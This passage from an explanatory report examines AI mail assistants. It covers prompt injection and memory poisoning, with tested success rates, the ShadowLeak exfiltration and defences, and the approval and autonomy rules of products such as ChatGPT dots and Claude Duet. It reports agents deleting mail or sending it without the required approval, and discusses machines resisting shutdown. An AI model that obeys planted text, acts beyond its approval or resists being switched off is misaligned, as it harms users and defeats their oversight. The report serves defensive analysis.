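| Acted on it once retrieved | 79% | 60% |

The two models differed mainly in what they stored. Once a false memory was stored, even the more careful model usually acted on it, so an assistant's best chance to stop the attack is before it saves anything. Across all stages, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. On unrelated tasks it succeeded in 5% or less, so a planted memory can go unused until a related task comes up.

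Pulipaka and colleagues also tested, on the public websites, some of the attacks that had worked in the laboratory. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, so the problem wasn't confined to the laboratory. This isn't a general success rate, though, because the researchers had chosen attacks that already worked.

Yang and colleagues added a hostile text to a single result that an agent received in its first task, then gave the agent further office, travel, banking or messaging work without interfering again. The agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems it used. When the researchers refined the text for each memory system, the range rose to between 30% and 71%.

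Those agents began with empty memories. In another experiment, the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, which is closer to what a regular user would have. The attack then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, partly because the agent had more memories it could retrieve instead of the planted text. In one system, it still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

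### Why a stored preference needs a source

A note in memory such as "prefers to pay rent into the new account" looks the same whether the user said it, the assistant inferred it or a fraudster wrote it. The assistant can treat these cases differently only if it records where each note came from. For the woman with the swimming club bulletins, the record might look like this:

| Note | Source | Reasonable use |
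|---|---|---|
| Never archive mail from the school | She typed it | Follow it |
| Archives club mail unread | The assistant inferred it from six bulletins | Use it for sorting, but ask before creating a filter |
| Swimming practice has moved to Thursday | An email from the club | Tell her what the club wrote |
| Prefers to pay rent into the new account | An email signed with her landlord's name | Don't store it as a preference; ask her |

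A good general rule would be that messages can supply facts, which the assistant attributes to the sender, but that the assistant learns preferences only from what the user says or does. This rule would restrict false memories that arrive through tools or other agents. In the *MemPoison* (2026) tests, these corrupted behaviour more often than false memories from the user's own input.

The assistant also has to keep a record of the source when it copies or summarises a note. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, an agent that acted on the planted text sometimes recorded the action as a new memory. Before the researchers refined the text, such copies were involved in 18% to 40% of the later tasks where the text resurfaced, depending on the memory system. If a user deleted only the original note, some copies would remain and would look like the assistant's own experience. If each copy were linked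 to the original email, software could delete them all together.

A record of sources can be wrong, as with Microsoft's buttons. The advertiser's request appears in the box where the user normally types, so a simple system would record it as her own words. The assistant should record that a link filled in the text, and ask her before saving anything from it.

Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This is worth doing, but a well-written false preference may seem familiar. Users could judge an entry much more easily if it also showed the sender and date of the email it came from.

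### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety document published with the model, includes results from a prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. The Opus 4.8 figure comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the others come from Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

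| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic published this comparison of its own models with its competitors', and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since. Yang and colleagues used Luna, the least resistant model in the table, for the main results of their memory experiments, so a stronger model might do better.

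Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, while 20% of attackers got through when they had 15 attempts. If each attempt had had an independent 3.1% chance, about 38% would have got through, so some situations are probably much easier to attack than others. A real attacker can also send the same message to many people. If the 3.1% rate applied to ordinary mailboxes, which it may not, one message sent to 10,000 of them would hijack about 310 assistants.

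In a separate test of browser agents, attackers had no success against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, though at 95% confidence the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be up to 2.3%. Attacks on Opus 4.8, released in May, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. Most of that model's protection therefore came from software that someone running it in another assistant might not have.

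Companies' own tests are hard to compare. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when an attack came directly through the chat, but higher rates when it came through tools and outside content. The higher rates are the relevant ones for an assistant that reads email, because email is outside content.

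### Whether the problem will go away

In its post about Atlas, OpenAI wrote that it expected to work on prompt injection "for years to come". It compared the problem to scams aimed at people and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning the same month, according to CyberScoop.

Based on Opus 5's results, The Decoder suggested that prompt injection might be solved for browsers. Schneier, a security specialist, thinks it is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Willison (2026) was impressed that about 6,000 attempts to attack one person's assistant failed in a public challenge. He still wouldn't recommend a system in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

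By Willison's test, an assistant could label mail even if attacks occasionally succeed. If the assistant could leak a bank statement, its design should limit the damage when the model fails.

### Defences that don't rely on the model's judgement

The most reliable defence is to give the assistant fewer powers. ShadowLeak needed an agent that read strangers' mail, had access to private data and could contact any website, and removing any one of these would have stopped the attack. An assistant that summarises the inbox, for example, rarely needs to open links in emails. The Spanish data protection authority similarly advises against combining unchecked email, sensitive information and automatic replies. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of sites that a task doesn't require.

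In another defence, called spotlighting, software marks untrusted outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a strict version that also told the model not to form memories from the marked text. It reduced the rate at which GPT-5.5 stored false memories about preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 4.6%, but GPT-5.4's rate fell only from 99.4% to 69.6%. They also tested optimised warnings without the marks. These reduced the rate for another model, Kimi K2.6, to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attacker could adapt to the warnings. Both methods depend on the model following instructions.

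Software outside the model can enforce the separation more strictly. Microsoft developed a system called FIDES for this purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It uses information-flow control, which labels data by origin, keeps those labels as the data moves, and blocks certain actions influenced by untrusted data. For example, if a stranger's email had contributed to a reply, the software could refuse to send the reply without the user's approval, even if the model had treated the email as trustworthy.

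This has a drawback, because people often want an assistant to act on what a message asks. When the swimming club tells parents to confirm a place by Friday, the woman would like her assistant to deal with it. A system that ignored every request in her mail would be safe but not very useful. A better one would tell her about the deadline and draft the confirmation, then leave her to send it.

The assistant's memory needs the same protection. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover planted memories. If the assistant saves text without its label, the label doesn't help in later sessions.

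Asking the user to confirm before sending is the last check, but frequent requests weaken it by causing approval fatigue. The assistant could ask less often by doing so mainly when a message is going to someone new, contains private information or was influenced by a stranger's text. As with changes to files, ordinary software, rather than the model, should show the user the recipient and the full message, since a hijacked model might describe a resignation letter as an out-of-office reply. Confirmation should also cover any other way of sending data out. In ShadowLeak, the agent disclosed a name and address by opening a web page, which few users would think of as sending anything.

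## ChatGPT dots and Claude Duet: how current assistants limit themselves

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a research preview of an assistant that used websites by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. On email sites, users had to watch it work. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists three areas of risk: harmful tasks, the model's mistakes and prompt injection. A user who was watching could catch some of the model's mistakes.

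The assistants that OpenAI and Anthropic launched in autumn 2026 are meant to keep working after the user closes the app. She can't supervise them as she could with the app open, so both companies rely mainly on rules about when the assistant may act alone and when it must ask.

### What a dot does unprompted

OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud. Consumers opt in by creating a dot and can then connect or disconnect apps in its profile, according to Engadget's *How to use a ChatGPT Dot when it rolls out to you*.

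According to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, a dot can use the connections its user has already made in ChatGPT, within the permissions she granted at the time. A user who connected Gmail months ago to have one conversation summarised could therefore give her new dot access to the whole mailbox without seeing another consent screen.

In September, an administrator had to enable dots before employees on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan could use them. OpenAI turned them on by default for that plan on 2 December and will start charging for them on 14 January 2027.

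When a dot has no task, it looks through connected apps for something useful to do, which OpenAI calls "proactive research". OpenAI limits it to reading during this research. It can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser or computer on its own, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* describes an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot found the omission, prepared an invoice and sent it once he approved. If the dot had been wrong, perhaps because the publication had already paid him, he could have rejected the invoice and lost only a few seconds.

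Read-only access is a good limit for work nobody requested. It would have protected Summer Yue's mail, and the ban on browser use would have made the ShadowLeak attack harder. But the limit applies only during research. A dot can remember what it reads and may use it later in a task where it has wider powers, so a false preference planted in an email could still do harm.

OpenAI also plans to give each dot its own email address, so that a user can forward it a quote or copy it into a conversation about scheduling. This could be the most precise form of access available, because a user who forwards three messages shares only those three, whereas no Gmail scope can be limited to particular senders or subjects. But everyone in a conversation who sees the dot's address could presumably write to it, so it would have to distinguish their requests from its user's.

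### Custom Rules and the separate check

Once a dot has a task, it can do more than read. The user can set Custom Rules for which actions it may take independently, which need her approval and which it must never take. OpenAI also has its own rules. For example, she must approve every purchase and must always do some sensitive jobs, such as changing a password, herself.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check on dots' actions. According to Tom's Guide, this check, called auto-review, covers actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information. It compares them with her instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements before they can proceed.

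Yue's instruction to wait had no such check. A separate check gives a second chance to catch a mistake, as long as the check still has the instruction.

How much the check helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dot drafts 20 emails a week and wrongly tries to send one in 100 without waiting for approval. If the check catches nine in ten of these, about one unapproved email a year gets through. Now suppose half of the errors come from ambiguous instructions, such as "sort things out with the plumber", which the check misreads in the same way. If it misses all of those and still catches nine in ten of the rest, nearly six a year get through.

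Users can reduce this risk by writing precise rules. For email, Tom's Guide suggests telling the dot never to send, forward or reply without approval of the exact wording and recipients, and that approval of one message doesn't cover future ones. Such a rule would have prevented the misunderstanding in which the user meant "reply to the plumber" as a request for a draft and the assistant took it as an instruction to send.

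Archiving is harder to cover with a rule. If the woman requires approval for every message the dot archives, she could get dozens of questions a day. If she allows all archiving, the dot may archive the swimming club's bulletin along with the newsletters. She could list senders whose mail it must not archive, but she would have to think of including the club before the dot made that mistake.

Tom's Guide also warns that telling a dot to respect a user's privacy doesn't restrict its access. If a user doesn't want the dot to read her medical mail, disconnecting the mailbox protects her better than telling the dot not to mention that mail.

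### Permission already given

OpenAI wants the December version of dots to avoid asking twice for the same permission. This is reasonable, since people tire of approval requests quickly, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how a dot decides that an earlier approval covers a new action.

Sometimes this is easy. If the woman has set a Custom Rule letting her dot accept her husband's calendar invitations, it doesn't need to ask about each one. If she approved a message telling volunteers about their shifts, and one copy bounced because of a mistyped address, she would probably be happy for the dot to resend it to the correct address.

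Other cases only look similar. Suppose she approved a message moving one volunteer from Saturday to Sunday, and that volunteer now asks to swap with someone else. The event and the recipient are the same, but the dot would be making a new decision that affects another person. In an example from Tom's Guide, a $100 budget for a coffee maker limits spending but doesn't mean the user wants one delivered tomorrow.

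OpenAI's rule on purchases should prevent that mistake. Its new payment service, ChatGPT Wallet, requires the user to approve every purchase and hides her card details from both the dot and the shop. According to Tom's Guide, it also requires biometric verification, such as a fingerprint. A dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' websites, so Tom's Guide recommends a single spending rule for every payment method.

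When a dot sends a message, it could show the user which earlier approval it relied on. A note such as "sent because you approved the shift changes on 3 December" would help her notice if the dot had applied an approval too broadly. OpenAI's new activity view shows what a dot is working on, what it is monitoring and its recent results, and lets her delete tasks. OpenAI doesn't mention whether the view also shows which approval a dot relied on.

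A user can pause a dot from its profile, but she may need to individually stop tasks she scheduled separately or work the dot has passed to OpenAI's other agents. This is better than having to guess the right stop phrase, but a person who presses "pause" in alarm will probably expect everything to stop.

### Whether Claude sends mail without asking

In August 2026, 9to5Google reported in a headline that Claude could send Gmail messages "even without your approval". According to Anthropic's help page, Claude could do this only in Auto mode or on business accounts whose owners allowed it, so by default it would still ask ordinary subscribers for approval.

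The headline may have become more accurate since October, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic gives Claude Code new 'auto mode'*, the mode approves safe actions and asks permission only for risky ones. If the new default also covers the Gmail connector, the user will see a request only when the software classifies her email as risky. A reply agreeing to the plumber's price might well pass as safe because it contains nothing secret or malicious, even though it commits her to paying him.

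Claude can also reach a mailbox through Claude for Chrome, a browser extension with separate permissions. The user can approve a single action or choose "Always allow actions on this site". On a mail site, the second option would cover both opening a newsletter and sending a letter to the landlord. Anthropic requires approval for every action on some websites, which would be a sensible rule for webmail.

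### What Duet asks about, and what it refuses

Anthropic announced Claude Duet, its closest equivalent to dots, on 21 October 2026. It is a research preview for paying subscribers in the United States, who must join a waitlist. Each morning it sends the user a briefing based on her email, calendar and other apps. It then checks those apps every few hours and contacts her when something needs her attention.

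CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* quotes Anthropic as saying that Duet "carries over your memory, skills, and connected apps" from the user's existing Claude account. This makes setup easy, but it also means that the user grants a lot of access in one decision. She may have connected her accounts to Claude one at a time, each for a particular task, and Duet now checks them all in the background. She would do well to review the list of connected apps before she starts using Duet.

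Duet should check with the user before sending a message, paying for something, signing a document or deleting anything, according to Anthropic's launch statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). A few days later, Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) described the messages more narrowly, as "potentially sensitive".

Under the broader wording, a user who lets Duet handle her mail sees every message before it goes out. Under the narrower one, she sees only the sensitive messages, and something has to decide which those are. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that the classifier behind auto mode approves Duet's other actions, so it would presumably approve the remaining messages too. Anthropic's launch statement is the better guide to what the company intends, but a careful user would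 test this with a harmless email to herself.

The approval request shows the proposed action, its content and its destination, including the recipients. It appears outside the model that does the work, so text in an email or on a web page can't answer it for the user. A separate automated check, also outside that model, assesses whether each action matches what the user wanted. Both follow the principle that a model that may have been deceived shouldn't approve its own actions.

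Making a payment or creating an account requires approval every time, which implies that one approval can cover several actions of some other kinds. The same rules apply to Duet's background routines.

Duet won't access another person's account, trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even if the user approves. These limits apply even to things the user could quickly do herself, probably because people sometimes approve a request they should have refused, and these mistakes can be very expensive.

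A rough calculation shows how a ban can make sense. Suppose that Duet saves the user two minutes on each genuine transfer, and that a fraudulent one costs her the equivalent of 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes. Suppose also that she would approve one fraudulent request in ten without noticing. If a share q of the requests is fraudulent, the average gain in minutes from allowing transfers with her approval is

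2(1 − q) − 0.1 × 3,000 × q

This is positive only when q is below about 0.0066, or one request in 150. Fraud is probably much rarer than that in most people's accounts today. But it could become more common if criminals learned that assistants could move money, and a ban removes that incentive.

### Private information in outgoing messages

Anthropic also restricts what Duet may put in a message or upload through its browser. A separate classifier checks what goes out, and Anthropic divides sensitive information into two classes.

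| Information | What Duet may do with it |
|---|---|
| Credentials, full payment card and bank account numbers, government identification numbers | Never share it, even when the user asks |
| Other private information, such as health and financial details | Share it only with the user's explicit consent; an instruction to send it can count as consent |

The rule for the first class will occasionally be a nuisance. If the woman's landlord needs her bank account number to return a deposit, she will have to send it herself. The benefit is that an attacker who takes control of Duet's model still has to get the number past the classifier.

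Consent is harder to judge in the second class. If she writes "tell the coach that Emma is missing practice because of her asthma", she has clearly chosen to share a health detail. But if she writes only "tell the coach why Emma can't come", Duet may have found the reason in an email from the doctor, and she may have expected it to say only that Emma was unwell. Duet should ask her in that case. If it sends her the draft for approval, she can at least remove the word "asthma".

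Emma's asthma is also her own private information. Duet looks for the user's consent, but a mailbox is full of private details about other people, who would not get an approval request.

When the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for the user's approval. Anthropic admits that, during the preview, the checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages. Accounts of the launch don't include its rate for either error.

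Both assistants can sign in to websites without exposing the user's passwords to the model. Dots use saved passwords. For Duet, the user types passwords into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts them and sends them directly to Duet's cloud browser. When Duet makes a request to a connected app, a separate service adds the sign-in token.

Anthropic warns that attackers could imitate its password form. A genuine password request appears only in the Claude app or on Claude's website, during a sign-in the user has started. An email from "Duet" asking for a password is therefore always fraudulent. However, a busy person who is used to approving Duet's requests might not check where this one came from.

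### Erasing what an assistant has learned

Suppose the woman connects her Gmail account to a dot, which reads several weeks of emails about a quarrel with her landlord. If she then disconnects Gmail, the dot can no longer open her emails, but it may still remember what it read about the quarrel.

According to OpenAI's privacy documentation, as reported by Tom's Guide, disconnecting an app prevents new access through that connection but doesn't erase what the dot has already retained. Disconnecting an app from Claude likewise stops new access for both Claude and Duet but leaves whatever is already in memory.

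A practical reason for this is that, by the time she disconnects Gmail, a note such as "she is looking for a new flat" may combine an email with something she said in a conversation and a viewing in her calendar. If the software kept a record of each note's sources, it could still delete the note when she disconnects, and the record would also help against planted preferences. Many users probably assume that removing the connection removes what came through it, and a company could correct that assumption with one sentence on the screen where they disconnect.

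When OpenAI widened access to dots in December, users also couldn't delete individual memories that a dot had stored, according to Tom's Guide. They have more control over ChatGPT's ordinary memory, where they can delete a wrong fact if they can see it.

If a dot has wrongly learned that the woman doesn't care about club mail, her main option is to correct it. That is a weak remedy, because assistants in the tests described earlier often failed to follow changed preferences even when they had stored the evidence. A Custom Rule about the club might work better, because the separate check could enforce it, but the dot would still hold the wrong belief, which could affect what it puts in her summaries.

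OpenAI also introduced a Privacy Center for dots in December. It is meant to help users manage choices such as what dots can access and do, and how OpenAI uses their information. The announcement doesn't mention whether users can edit or delete individual memories there.

Duet keeps conversation history and memory until the user deletes the history or resets the memory. Deleting the account removes everything. Resetting the memory to remove one wrong preference would also discard the correct ones, learned perhaps over several months, so most people would probably put up with the wrong one.

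The December expansion brought dots to the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, where data protection law gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. OpenAI might be able to satisfy that right by handling individual requests, but a list of memories with a delete button beside each would be much easier for everyone and would let users find mistakes they don't know about.

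### Errors that no request for approval will catch

According to NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?*, Anthropic admits that Duet can misunderstand a conversation or misjudge how urgent something is. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* adds that Duet can miss updates that arrive between its checks.

Approval requests don't help with these errors, because they only let the user stop something Duet is about to do. When Duet wrongly decides that a message can wait, it proposes nothing for her to refuse. If it treats the swimming club's bulletin as routine news, it breaks none of its rules, but the girl loses her place just as she would have if a careless command had archived the message.

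The interval between checks adds a smaller risk. If Duet checks the mailbox every four hours, it has about a one in four chance of seeing a message within an hour of its arrival. Few emails need an answer that quickly, and a person at work might not do much better. But someone who has stopped checking her inbox because she relies on Duet may not realise that Duet checks it only a few times a day.

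Duet checks at intervals because checking nonstop would use up a user's plan limits much faster, Anthropic says in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. The company is still testing Duet's judgment about when to contact people, and says users will be able to set how often it messages them and about what.

Users can't make up for these weaknesses by watching Duet work. In the preview, they can follow its progress on a task list and give it instructions, but they can't see or take over its browser, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's Claude Duet AI agent can manage your work* reports. Operator, by contrast, required users to watch it on email sites. Anthropic would do well to let users watch Duet's browser before a wider release, if only so that they can see what happened when a task goes wrong.

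### Muse and Gemini Spark

Meta's assistant, Muse, reached the public before dots and Duet. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded it about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express. Muse can monitor prices, flag calendar conflicts and keep working after the user closes the app, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus now includes Dots*. Users can reach it through WhatsApp. It also writes one of Siegler's morning mail summaries.

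Google's equivalent is Gemini Spark, which it describes as "your 24/7 personal AI agent". It is a different product from the Gemini features in Gmail.

Much less is known about the rules for Muse and Spark than about those for dots and Duet, so the table has gaps, marked with a dash.

| | ChatGPT dots | Claude Duet | Meta's Muse | Gemini Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default state | Opt-in for consumers; default-on for Enterprise | Opt-in, through a US waitlist | Opt-in; the user installs an app | — |
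| Unprompted actions | Reads connected apps and looks for useful work, without sending or changing anything | Sends a morning briefing, checks apps every few hours and prepares replies | Summarises mail, monitors prices and flags calendar conflicts | — |
| Actions needing approval | Purchases, other important actions, and whatever the user adds in Custom Rules | Sending messages (perhaps only sensitive ones), paying, signing, deleting and creating accounts | — | — |
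| Barred actions | Changing passwords and some other sensitive jobs; anything the user blocks | Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, accessing another person's account, and sharing card or identity numbers | — | — |
| Control of memory | No deletion of single memories; disconnecting an app erases nothing | The user can delete history or reset memory; disconnecting an app erases nothing | — | — |

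Muse and Spark may have such rules despite the gaps. Someone choosing an assistant for her mailbox should look for the missing answers before connecting it, starting with the rows on approval and memory.

Dots and Duet differ most in who sets the limits. OpenAI lets users allow, restrict or block actions through Custom Rules, while Anthropic sets more of the limits itself, including some that users can't override. Custom Rules suit people who know what they want and will spend an evening setting them up. Most people probably won't, so the built-in limits matter more for them.

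Other companies can also limit what an assistant does. Shortly after Muse's launch, a large online retailer, apparently Amazon, blocked it from its shopping site, citing privacy and security risks. The retailer also has a commercial interest in how people reach its site, so its decision is weak evidence about Muse's safety.

### What the companies claim and what outsiders have tested

Almost everything known about the limits on dots and Duet comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, either directly or through news reports of their statements. These statements are good evidence of how the companies designed the products, but weaker evidence of how often the design works.

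OpenAI says it tests whether dots follow instructions such as to draft an email and wait for approval before sending it. Its December announcement gives no failure rates and refers readers to a system card for more about the testing. Tom's Guide thought OpenAI's safety tests might help explain why the company limited the September launch to its more expensive plans. If so, the wider release in December suggests that OpenAI thought the protections had improved enough, but the announcement doesn't show how much they had improved.

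Journalists' experience is mostly favourable but doesn't test the rules. In Tom's Guide's *Stop prompting ChatGPT*, a writer who had used dots for two months recommends giving a dot a job description that states its responsibilities and what it may decide. She has the dot interview her first, so that she can correct its assumptions, and makes it wait for her approval before it starts. This is good advice because it lets her read some of what the dot would otherwise infer. Her account doesn't show what the dot would do with an instruction that got in the way of its task or that it had only partly retained.

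An outside researcher could test the approval rules without access to the models. She could set up a mailbox with invented correspondence, tell the assistant never to send without asking, and give it several hundred tasks likely to make it send anyway. Some should come after many hours of other work, when the instruction is old, and others just after she has approved a similar message. If the assistant asked first in all 300 varied tasks, she could be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 1% of such cases. For a person who sends 20 messages a week through an assistant, a 1% failure rate could still mean up to ten unapproved emails a year.

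She would also have to repeat the test. At launch, dots ran on one model, GPT-6 Astra. By December, OpenAI had added other models and changed when a dot asks for permission, so a result from October might not describe the assistant that Plus subscribers received.

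## Proposals for how much authority an assistant should hold

OpenAI and Anthropic set the limits on dots and Duet themselves and can change them. Researchers and lawyers have proposed more general ways to decide what an assistant may do alone and who is responsible for the result.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat this as a design choice, separate from the agent's abilities and tools, so a very capable assistant has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each step, and a simple program that does sums all day without supervision has high autonomy.

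They name their five levels after the user's role. The table applies the levels to one task, dealing with the mail that piled up during a holiday.

| Level | User's role | What the assistant does | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Summarises a thread or drafts a reply when she asks | She does the planning and approves anything it suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | Sorts newsletters while she answers the school | She can edit its work or take over at any time |
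| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking her which senders matter | She gives feedback, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Clears the inbox, stopping only when stuck or before actions such as sending | She approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Handles everything, including the replies | She can read a log and shut it down |

When dots and Duet stop for approval before an important action, their users are approvers. Feng and colleagues think this level suits work with many low-stakes decisions. They leave open how to keep approvers from agreeing without reading, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are important enough to ask about.

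A single level can't describe a whole mail assistant, because the same product might archive freely, ask before sending and refuse to transfer money. The levels are more useful when applied separately to each kind of action, as Maes did with her thresholds. They also describe how an assistant is designed to act, which may differ from how it does act. Summer Yue thought she was an approver, but OpenClaw deleted her mail as if she were an observer.

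Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it operates. The developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent's tools changed, so adding a send command to a mail connector would trigger a new review.

In the proposed test, the agent first attempts its tasks without help, and the tester then adds user involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, but a user also needs to know whether it will act without approval. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, and an assistant succeeds in 80% of tasks without help and 95% when a user can approve its actions. In the other 5%, it sends mail without waiting for approval. It would fail the first round and pass the second, and it could receive a level 4 certificate despite the unapproved messages. A certifier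 would need to count unapproved actions separately.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which covers agents that companies build for internal use, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But frameworks don't all use the level names in the same way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists another scale on which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI's role instead of the user's, and come in the opposite order.

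### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that developers should never build agents at the top of the scale. Their argument has four main premises:

1. The more control people give up to an agent, the more risks they face.
2. Some of these risks are severe and lead to others. If an attacker makes an agent leak private information, for example, the leak can then damage the user's finances or reputation.
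3. An agent that can write and run its own code without preset limits could override human control.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, and systems that leave people some control offer a better balance.

Mitchell and colleagues based this on a review of products, research and news reports, which they sorted under 14 values such as privacy, efficiency and safety. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. The first premise fits the case of Tassos M., who lost a drive after letting Antigravity run commands without asking. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code are evidence against it, since they show less serious harm in auto mode than in sessions with manual approval. The comparison was weak, but it suggests that replacing a tired approver with a good automatic check may not increase the risk.

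The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Mitchell and colleagues themselves acknowledge that more autonomy can make an assistant more efficient and more helpful to the user. Some people also find it a burden to approve each action, for instance because they are ill or find screens hard to use. Waiting for approval can also defeat the purpose of a task. If a hospital offers a cancelled appointment to the first patient who replies, an assistant that waits for its user to finish a meeting will probably lose it. Feng and colleagues add that a user's involvement can make the result worse when the material is too complex for her to follow.

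Mitchell and colleagues could answer that the patient stays in control because she can authorise such replies in advance. This is a good answer, but it also shows how little their conclusion rules out. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints. An assistant that answered all of someone's mail without asking, using only a fixed send command, would not meet this definition, while one that wrote its own script to tidy a desktop would come much closer. Their argument is therefore more useful for deciding whether a file assistant should have terminal access than for deciding when a mail assistant should ask.

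### A credential that expires on Friday

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a more precise form of permission, built on OAuth 2.0 and the related sign-in standard OpenID Connect. The user signs in with an identity provider and registers her assistant there. She then issues a delegation token, a digitally signed statement of what the assistant may do for her. When the assistant contacts a service, the service checks the signature, the identities of the user and the assistant, and the token's limits before allowing any action.

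If the woman told her assistant to "reply to scheduling mail until Friday", the credential might contain the following.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| User | Her account, confirmed by the identity provider |
| Assistant | The identifier of this particular assistant |
| Purpose | Reply to scheduling mail |
| May read | Threads that contain a calendar invitation or come from six listed senders; the free and busy times in her calendar |
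| May do | Reply within those threads, up to 20 times a day |
| May not do | Write to anyone new, attach files, make payments or delete mail |
| Expires | Friday 11 December 2026, 6 pm, Dublin time |
| Cancellation and records | Addresses where a service can check whether she has cancelled the credential and record its use |
| Signature | Hers |

The expiry date may be the most useful part for a household. Unlike consent to a Gmail scope, this permission would end on Friday even if she forgot about it.

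The purpose is much harder to enforce than the date. Suppose the plumber writes, "I can come on Thursday at two, and it will be €400." The email is about scheduling, but replying "Thursday is fine" might also accept his price. Software can easily block a reply to a new address, but it can't reliably determine what a sentence commits her to. South and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend exact limits on resources such as folders, accounts and websites as the foundation, with instructions in ordinary language only as guidance.

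A language model could translate her sentence into exact rules for her to review, but she might miss an error in the translation. The mail service would have to enforce these rules, which are more precise than Gmail's current scopes. The identity provider could also see which services the assistant visits and build a profile of her from them.

Assistants also have no common format for passing authority to other agents. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that a US standards project and industry guidelines both describe this gap as blocking adoption by businesses. If her assistant handed the scheduling to a second agent, the plumber's software might have no standard way to check who had authorised what. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes fields for the chain of delegation, its purpose and its constraints. Only the field identifying the most recent delegator is compulsory, so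 a valid credential could contain no limits.

### Why an uncertain assistant gains by asking

A credential restricts an assistant from outside. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a machine would have its own reason to let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. But they showed that a machine can have a reason to allow it if it aims to benefit the person and is unsure what she wants.

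In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action's value to her is U, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting gives her the good outcomes without the bad ones.

For example, an assistant is deciding whether to accept a dinner invitation for Saturday. It estimates a 70% chance that the woman wants to go, in which case accepting is worth 4 to her. If she doesn't want to go, accepting costs her 6. The average results are:

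- Accept at once: 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0
- Do nothing: 0
- Ask first: 0.7 × 4 = 2.8

Asking the user first is worth 1.8 more than accepting immediately. Horvitz's rule for Lookout uses similar reasoning but also accounts for the burden of asking. In the game, an assistant with this goal would also do worse if it disabled the user's means of stopping it.

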